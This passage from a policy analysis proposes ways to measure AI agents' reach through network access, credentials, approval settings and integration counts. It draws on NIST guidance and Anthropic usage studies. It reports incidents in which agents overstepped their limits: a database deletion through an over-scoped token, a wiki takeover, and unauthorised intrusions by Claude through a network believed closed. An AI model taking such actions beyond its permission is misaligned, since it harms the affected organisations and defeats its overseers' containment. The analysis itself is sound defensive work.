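Narrower credentials would have helped in some cases. A token that could change only domains would have saved PocketOS's database, and a GitHub login that couldn't create public repositories would have stopped many of the screenshots. But OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't have narrowed the credentials their agents found on the internet or took from other organisations. Network restrictions were the limit that mattered for those agents, and at both companies they were weaker than staff believed. A review of an agent's reach therefore has to test whether the network is closed, because the settings and the agent's instructions may both be wrong.

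### How incidents become public

Eight cases are too few to show how common each route is, and they aren't a random sample. Journalists and researchers mostly report incidents that did visible harm. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them. The Australian prime minister said that OpenAI gave no notice of the Medicare breach until 10 September, about three months after it happened. He said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had written about it.

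Incident databases reflect this selection too. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents collects its cases automatically from news sources. These collections are also hard to sort by access route. The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS case under the system involved, on its *Railway API* page, and the summary mentions a broadly scoped token. To find out how often agents use credentials that nobody meant them to have, a researcher would still need to read the reports one by one, and many reports, like those on Medicare, don't include that information.

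The known cases also come mainly from coding agents and from tests in which a model was told to attack something. Both kinds of agent usually have a shell, so general-purpose tools would feature in most of their incidents even if those tools were no more dangerous than integrations. Similarly, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler doesn't think the two disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, which appeared nine days apart, establish a pattern across the industry, though it considers the risk no longer hypothetical.

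Anthropic is unusual in reporting how many runs its incidents came from. It found six runs that led to unauthorised access among 141,006 in which Claude could have got onto the internet, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because many of the tests asked the model to break into something and ran without the safeguards of the public products. The rate among runs that had an open connection could be much higher, because the total includes runs where Claude could have got internet access but didn't.

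To compare the danger of general-purpose tools and integrations, we would need to know how many actions agents take through each, as well as how many incidents involve each. Suppose general-purpose tools accounted for 95% of agents' actions and 90% of harmful incidents. Integrations would then account for 5% of the actions and 10% of the incidents, so they would be about twice as risky per action despite being involved in far fewer incidents.

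## How could reach be measured from environments and credentials?

Incident reports show how an agent got into a system, but only afterwards. Estimating reach beforehand requires knowing where agents run, what they can connect to and which credentials they can use. Nobody could collect this information for every agent, but samples could give a reasonable estimate, as surveys do for household income. The people collecting the samples would first have to agree on categories.

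### A grid of permissions and environments

In January 2025, about 140 experts attended a workshop held by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They suggested seven ways to classify agents' tools, including by what a tool does, how severe or reversible its effects are, and how easy it is to monitor. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, develops two classifications from the discussion.

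Stein labeled published tools by function. Perception tools let a model observe something, reasoning tools help it plan or calculate, and action tools let it change something. Action tools include those that run code, control a screen, make phone calls, log in to accounts or solve CAPTCHAs.

The other classification is a grid that combines what a tool may change with where the agent uses it. The cells contain examples.

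| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Looking up documents in a chosen collection | Using one application through its screen or API | Coding in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | Researching a question on the open web | Using a browser | Controlling a whole computer |

An agent's place in the grid depends on its setup as well as its tools. A shell belongs on the left if it can only read one folder and on the right if it has full rights. NIST points out that many deployments restrict tools, such as code execution, that could otherwise do almost anything. A register of published tools can't show these restrictions.

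The rows are less useful for measuring reach, because they mainly show whether an agent encounters material from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions. They don't show how many systems the agent can contact, and the grid leaves out credentials. Agent B, the invented agent with keys to 74 systems besides its laptop, would be in the trusted row if it worked only in its company's repositories. An agent controlling an empty virtual desktop with web access would be in the untrusted row, although it could do far less damage.

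People may also misjudge which environments they can trust. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) warn that staff may paste unchecked text into files that an agent reads, and that a search tool may make an environment untrusted. They list ten factors that affect a deployment's security. Two of these, the actions an agent may take and its isolation from sensitive systems, largely determine its reach. Most of the others affect how easily an attacker could hijack the agent or whether anyone would notice.

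The grid's columns could therefore be useful for measuring reach, but the rows need to be replaced with facts about networks, machines and credentials.

### Where agents run and what they can connect to

Two fairly simple measures are the share of agent sessions with open internet access and the share that run on a person's own computer instead of in a sandbox. When an agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer has both figures because it sets up the environment. On a laptop, the harness can usually detect whether its own sandbox is on, but the employer's network may block some addresses without the harness detecting it.

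Public documents contain little information about agents' environments or credentials. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to record 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and selected products that were ready to use, could do general work with little supervision, and either attracted wide interest or came from a large or prominent developer. They used public information and ran no tests. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

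Nine of the 30 agents had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, and 20 had documented MCP support. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 had no public information. Developers have a reason to advertise integrations, since customers look for them, but less reason to describe how they contain an agent. Anyone who relies on public documents will therefore learn more about integrations than about environments.

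The count of nine is a minimum, because a developer may use a sandbox without documenting it. It also counts products rather than sessions. If one sandboxed product ran 90% of all sessions, most sessions would be in a sandbox even if the other 29 products had no sandbox. Some products without a documented sandbox may also have limited reach. Staufer and colleagues note that agents in HubSpot, a sales and marketing platform, work mainly with internal databases and company tools, which creates "a natural sandbox".

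Recorded settings can also be wrong. Anthropic's security tests had an open internet connection that the company believed was closed. A harness could try to contact an outside address at the start of each session and record the result. This check would have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests but not the indirect one at OpenAI, where agents reached the internet through a package service.

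Separate figures for networks and credentials aren't enough either, because an agent usually needs both to get into a private system. Suppose 60% of sessions have open internet access and 60% have a credential that can change a company's live systems. The share with both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%:

smallest possible overlap = 60% + 60% − 100% = 20%

largest possible overlap = 60%

The sessions with both are the ones that matter most, so developers would need to publish that share as well.

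### Which credentials agents have

A full list of an agent's credentials would include the system each one opens, its scope, its expiry date and the person who granted it. Usually no single party has all of this information. At PocketOS, for example, Railway's system held the token's true scope, but the founder didn't know it. The service that issued a token has a record of its scope but may have no record that an agent uses it. An employer's sign-in system lists the services each employee can open but not the keys a developer has pasted into a file. A program on the developer's laptop could find those keys but might not be able to determine what they allow.

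The available figures mostly describe credentials that have already leaked, such as the secrets Apiiro counted in Claude Code settings files on GitHub. These counts show that people handle keys carelessly, but they don't measure how many keys a typical agent can use, because most keys never appear in a public repository.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some indirect evidence in its analysis of why Claude Code stops without being interrupted by a user. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 12% of these stops were to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. Missing access is therefore a common obstacle even for agents that have a shell. The figure doesn't show how often users then supplied what the agent asked for, or how long they left it available.

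Researchers who can't get full lists could ask only how much access the agent's most powerful credential gives it in each session. The answers could follow the columns of CAISI's grid: none, read only, constrained write, or write. This would hide the difference between one powerful credential and fifty, but a company could answer without revealing which systems its credentials open.

### Access granted and access used

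One way to measure unneeded access is to compare what an agent used with what it could have used:

share of reach used = systems the agent opened in a period ÷ systems within its reach

If Agent B can reach 75 systems and opens six of them in a month, it has used 8% of its reach. Its owner could then ask whether it needs access to the other 69. A low share doesn't always mean the agent has too much access, because an agent that restores backups, for example, may need a key that it uses only in emergencies.

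Large cloud providers show customers which of an account's permissions have gone unused. But if a developer opened twenty systems and an agent using the same account opened six, the provider's log may attribute all of them to the developer. A company can't calculate the agent's share unless the agent has its own account or the harness keeps a separate log.

The most relevant published figures are about permission to run commands without asking. Claude Code used to ask its user before each action by default, but users could write rules that let certain shell commands run automatically. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything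 run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. If these are all shares of active users, about 1.5% had written only narrower rules.

Such rules are much broader than most tasks require. The figures don't show how many of the permitted commands the agents ran, so they can't be used to compare what was permitted with what was used. They also come from a post promoting a replacement for manual approval, which gave Anthropic a reason to choose figures that make manual approval look weak. To make the comparison, independent researchers would need access to settings files and command logs from the same users.

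### Approval settings

A rule that lets an agent run Python without asking removes a chance for the user to refuse, but it doesn't give the agent access to any new system. Approval settings therefore affect how much harm to expect from an agent but not its reach, and a measure that combined the two would be hard to interpret.

Developers can record these settings for every session, and Anthropic has published more about them than about networks or credentials. It found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but step in when something goes wrong instead of checking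 every action in advance. Stepping in works when an agent is slowly taking the wrong approach to a problem, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request.

Changes to the product can also distort these figures. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive. Auto mode ignores users' broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file. A researcher who counted broad rules in September would therefore have found many that had no effect, and manual approvals would have fallen in August even if nobody had become more trusting.

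Comparing products is even harder because they ask for approval at different points. Staufer and colleagues found three command-line agents that asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents that asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. All seven ask for approval, but a user of the browser agents would see far fewer requests. A measure that allows comparison would have to specify the action, for example by recording whether an agent can delete a file or send a payment without asking.

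### What agents do with their access

The Anthropic study also covers agents built by thousands of the company's customers. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API and had Claude assess each for risk, independence and human involvement. Of these calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

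These are among the best public figures on what agents do, but they have several weaknesses. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. The researchers couldn't tell real actions from tests, and they suspect that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations. They also couldn't link calls from the same agent, so if an agent read a customer list and then emailed it to a stranger, these would count as two unrelated actions. Because the sample consists of calls, an agent that edits a file 500 times counts for far more than one that makes a single large payment.

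The figures also don't measure what the agents could have done. Irreversible actions are rare in the sample, but many more agents may have had credentials that allowed them. Before the deletion at PocketOS, the agent's record might have contained no irreversible actions, even though the token that allowed the deletion was already on the machine.

The study comes close to measuring reach when it counts restricted permissions as a safeguard. But its 80% figure also includes agents whose only safeguard is human approval, so readers can't tell how many had restricted access. Anthropic could publish that share separately without collecting new data, although Claude would still be inferring the restrictions from the text accompanying each call.

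### What official guidance covers

To calculate reach, companies would need records that many don't yet keep. Governments have started to address this as a problem of identity and access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible NIST project on the subject. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper is about how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can access company systems with little supervision. It received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

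NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project is still at an early stage and open for comments. In a post based on the responses, NIST says that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades, and recommends building on existing standards. Doing so should make reach easier to measure, since companies already keep some of these records for staff and ordinary software.

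In May 2026, six security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks when it announced the guidance. Privilege escalation means gaining more access than someone intended to give, and an accountability gap means nobody can establish who was responsible for an action.

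A company could investigate both problems with the records it would need to calculate reach. For each agent, it would record which account the agent uses, where it runs, which addresses it can contact, and which credentials are available. For each credential, it would record the scope, the expiry date, who granted it, and when the agent last used it. Hayum and colleagues also recommend complete, unalterable logs of what agents do, because an agent may act differently each time it runs, so investigators can't reproduce a session by running it again. These logs alone would not be enough to calculate reach, because they leave out credentials the agent never used.

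### Problems with collecting the data

These records would be sensitive because a list of a company's agents and the keys available to each would be very useful to an attacker. A harness that searched laptops for credentials would also alarm many users, even if it reported only the total. Companies could publish percentages instead of lists. Anthropic already publishes percentages on how its agents are used, including in a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. But to protect privacy, the Anthropic autonomy study leaves out groups of actions that involve too few calls or customers, and these could easily include an unusual but dangerous use.

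Outsiders also have to trust the company that publishes the figures. In its submission to CAISI, Anthropic concedes that no single company's users are representative, and asks NIST to help companies agree on definitions so that their findings can be compared. Anthropic prefers encouragement to detailed technical rules. Staufer and colleagues, who found most of the safety information missing, suggest that voluntary reporting isn't enough and that governments may need to make reporting mandatory. Their evidence is stronger, since developers have had the chance to publish such facts and mostly haven't. A requirement could still be limited to a few percentages that an independent auditor checks.

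Scopes are often difficult to read because services describe them in different ways. Anthropic also says that support for narrow scopes, such as permission to pay only certain recipients, is uneven. Sorting every credential into read-only, constrained write and write would let researchers compare services, but people would disagree about some cases. For example, a token that can change web domains but not delete storage is constrained in one sense, but it could still take a company's website offline. Researchers could have several people classify the same credentials and publish how often they agree, as Stein did for tools.

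An agent's access can also change within an hour. Suppose an agent can reach ten systems throughout an eight-hour day, and two more for one hour while its user is logged in to the bank and the payroll. Its average reach is barely more than ten:

average reach = (7 hours × 10 systems + 1 hour × 12 systems) ÷ 8 hours = 10.25 systems

The agent's highest reach is 12 systems, but a single check at the wrong time would miss the two that matter most. An estimate of possible harm should use the highest figure. A harness could record that figure by updating the total whenever the user logs in or adds a key, although it might miss a login in another program.

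Reach is worth measuring even though many agents probably use only a small part of it. Anthropic describes a similar gap in how long agents work alone. In early January 2026, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, although the company believes its models could have handled more independence. A firm deciding how to protect its payroll still needs to know which agents could open it, even if they rarely do.

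The objection about sectors is harder to answer. Even if researchers found that the average agent can reach 30 systems, they wouldn't know whether agents are spreading in medicine or finance. They could group the figures by the organization using each agent, but an agent at a hospital may be processing patient records or just writing advertisements. They could label each system by sector instead, but that would require the detailed lists that companies are least willing to share.

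### The case for keeping integration counts

Counts of integrations are much better than lists of network settings at showing regulators which sectors developers are building for. They are public and dated, and they cover agents that run on any developer's models, whereas Anthropic's data cover only agents that run on Anthropic's models. Stein found that consequential jobs in finance had many more action tools than the general pattern would predict. Tools for medicine helped with tasks such as processing images but not with authorising prescriptions.

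Download counts can also show whether developers are installing a larger share of tools that can change things, which matters for reach. These action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The usual doubts about the download figures apply, but the increase is large.

Counting only official servers, which companies publish themselves, would exclude many hobby projects and duplicates. In Stein's data, these servers provide about 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A new official server is also evidence that a business has decided to let agents use its service.

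For some agents, integrations measure reach quite well. A chat assistant like Agent A has only its twelve integrations, so its owner can learn a lot by counting them. This fits Anthropic's description of an agent's tools as the outer boundary of what it can do. Later in the same submission, Anthropic says that the environment sets the outer limit, which suits an agent with a shell.

Stein sees tool counts as most useful for early, exploratory questions, to be followed by surveys, interviews and usage data. Tracking published skills, as Stein suggests, could recover some of the detail that a browser or shell hides. If developers start publishing skills for filing tax returns on a government website, a regulator would learn that people want agents to do this work, even if no tax integration exists.

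Counts of skills have many of the same weaknesses as counts of integrations. The boat company would have no reason to publish its instructions for moving bookings, and one popular task might have hundreds of near-identical skills, especially if models write them. It is still sensible to count skills alongside integrations, but those counts can't replace information about credentials.

Each measure is best suited to a different question:

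| Question | Best measure | Who has the data | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm could agents do? | Highest reach, calculated from network access and credentials, with separate totals for reading and changing | Employers, agent developers and the services that issue credentials | Effects through other programs, and how important each system is |
| Which sectors are adopting agents? | Dated counts of official integrations and published skills, with downloads where available | Anyone who collects public listings | Private tools, and most work done through a browser or shell |
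| What are agents actually doing? | Samples of session logs that include every kind of tool | Agent developers, and employers that keep logs | Access that agents have but don't use |
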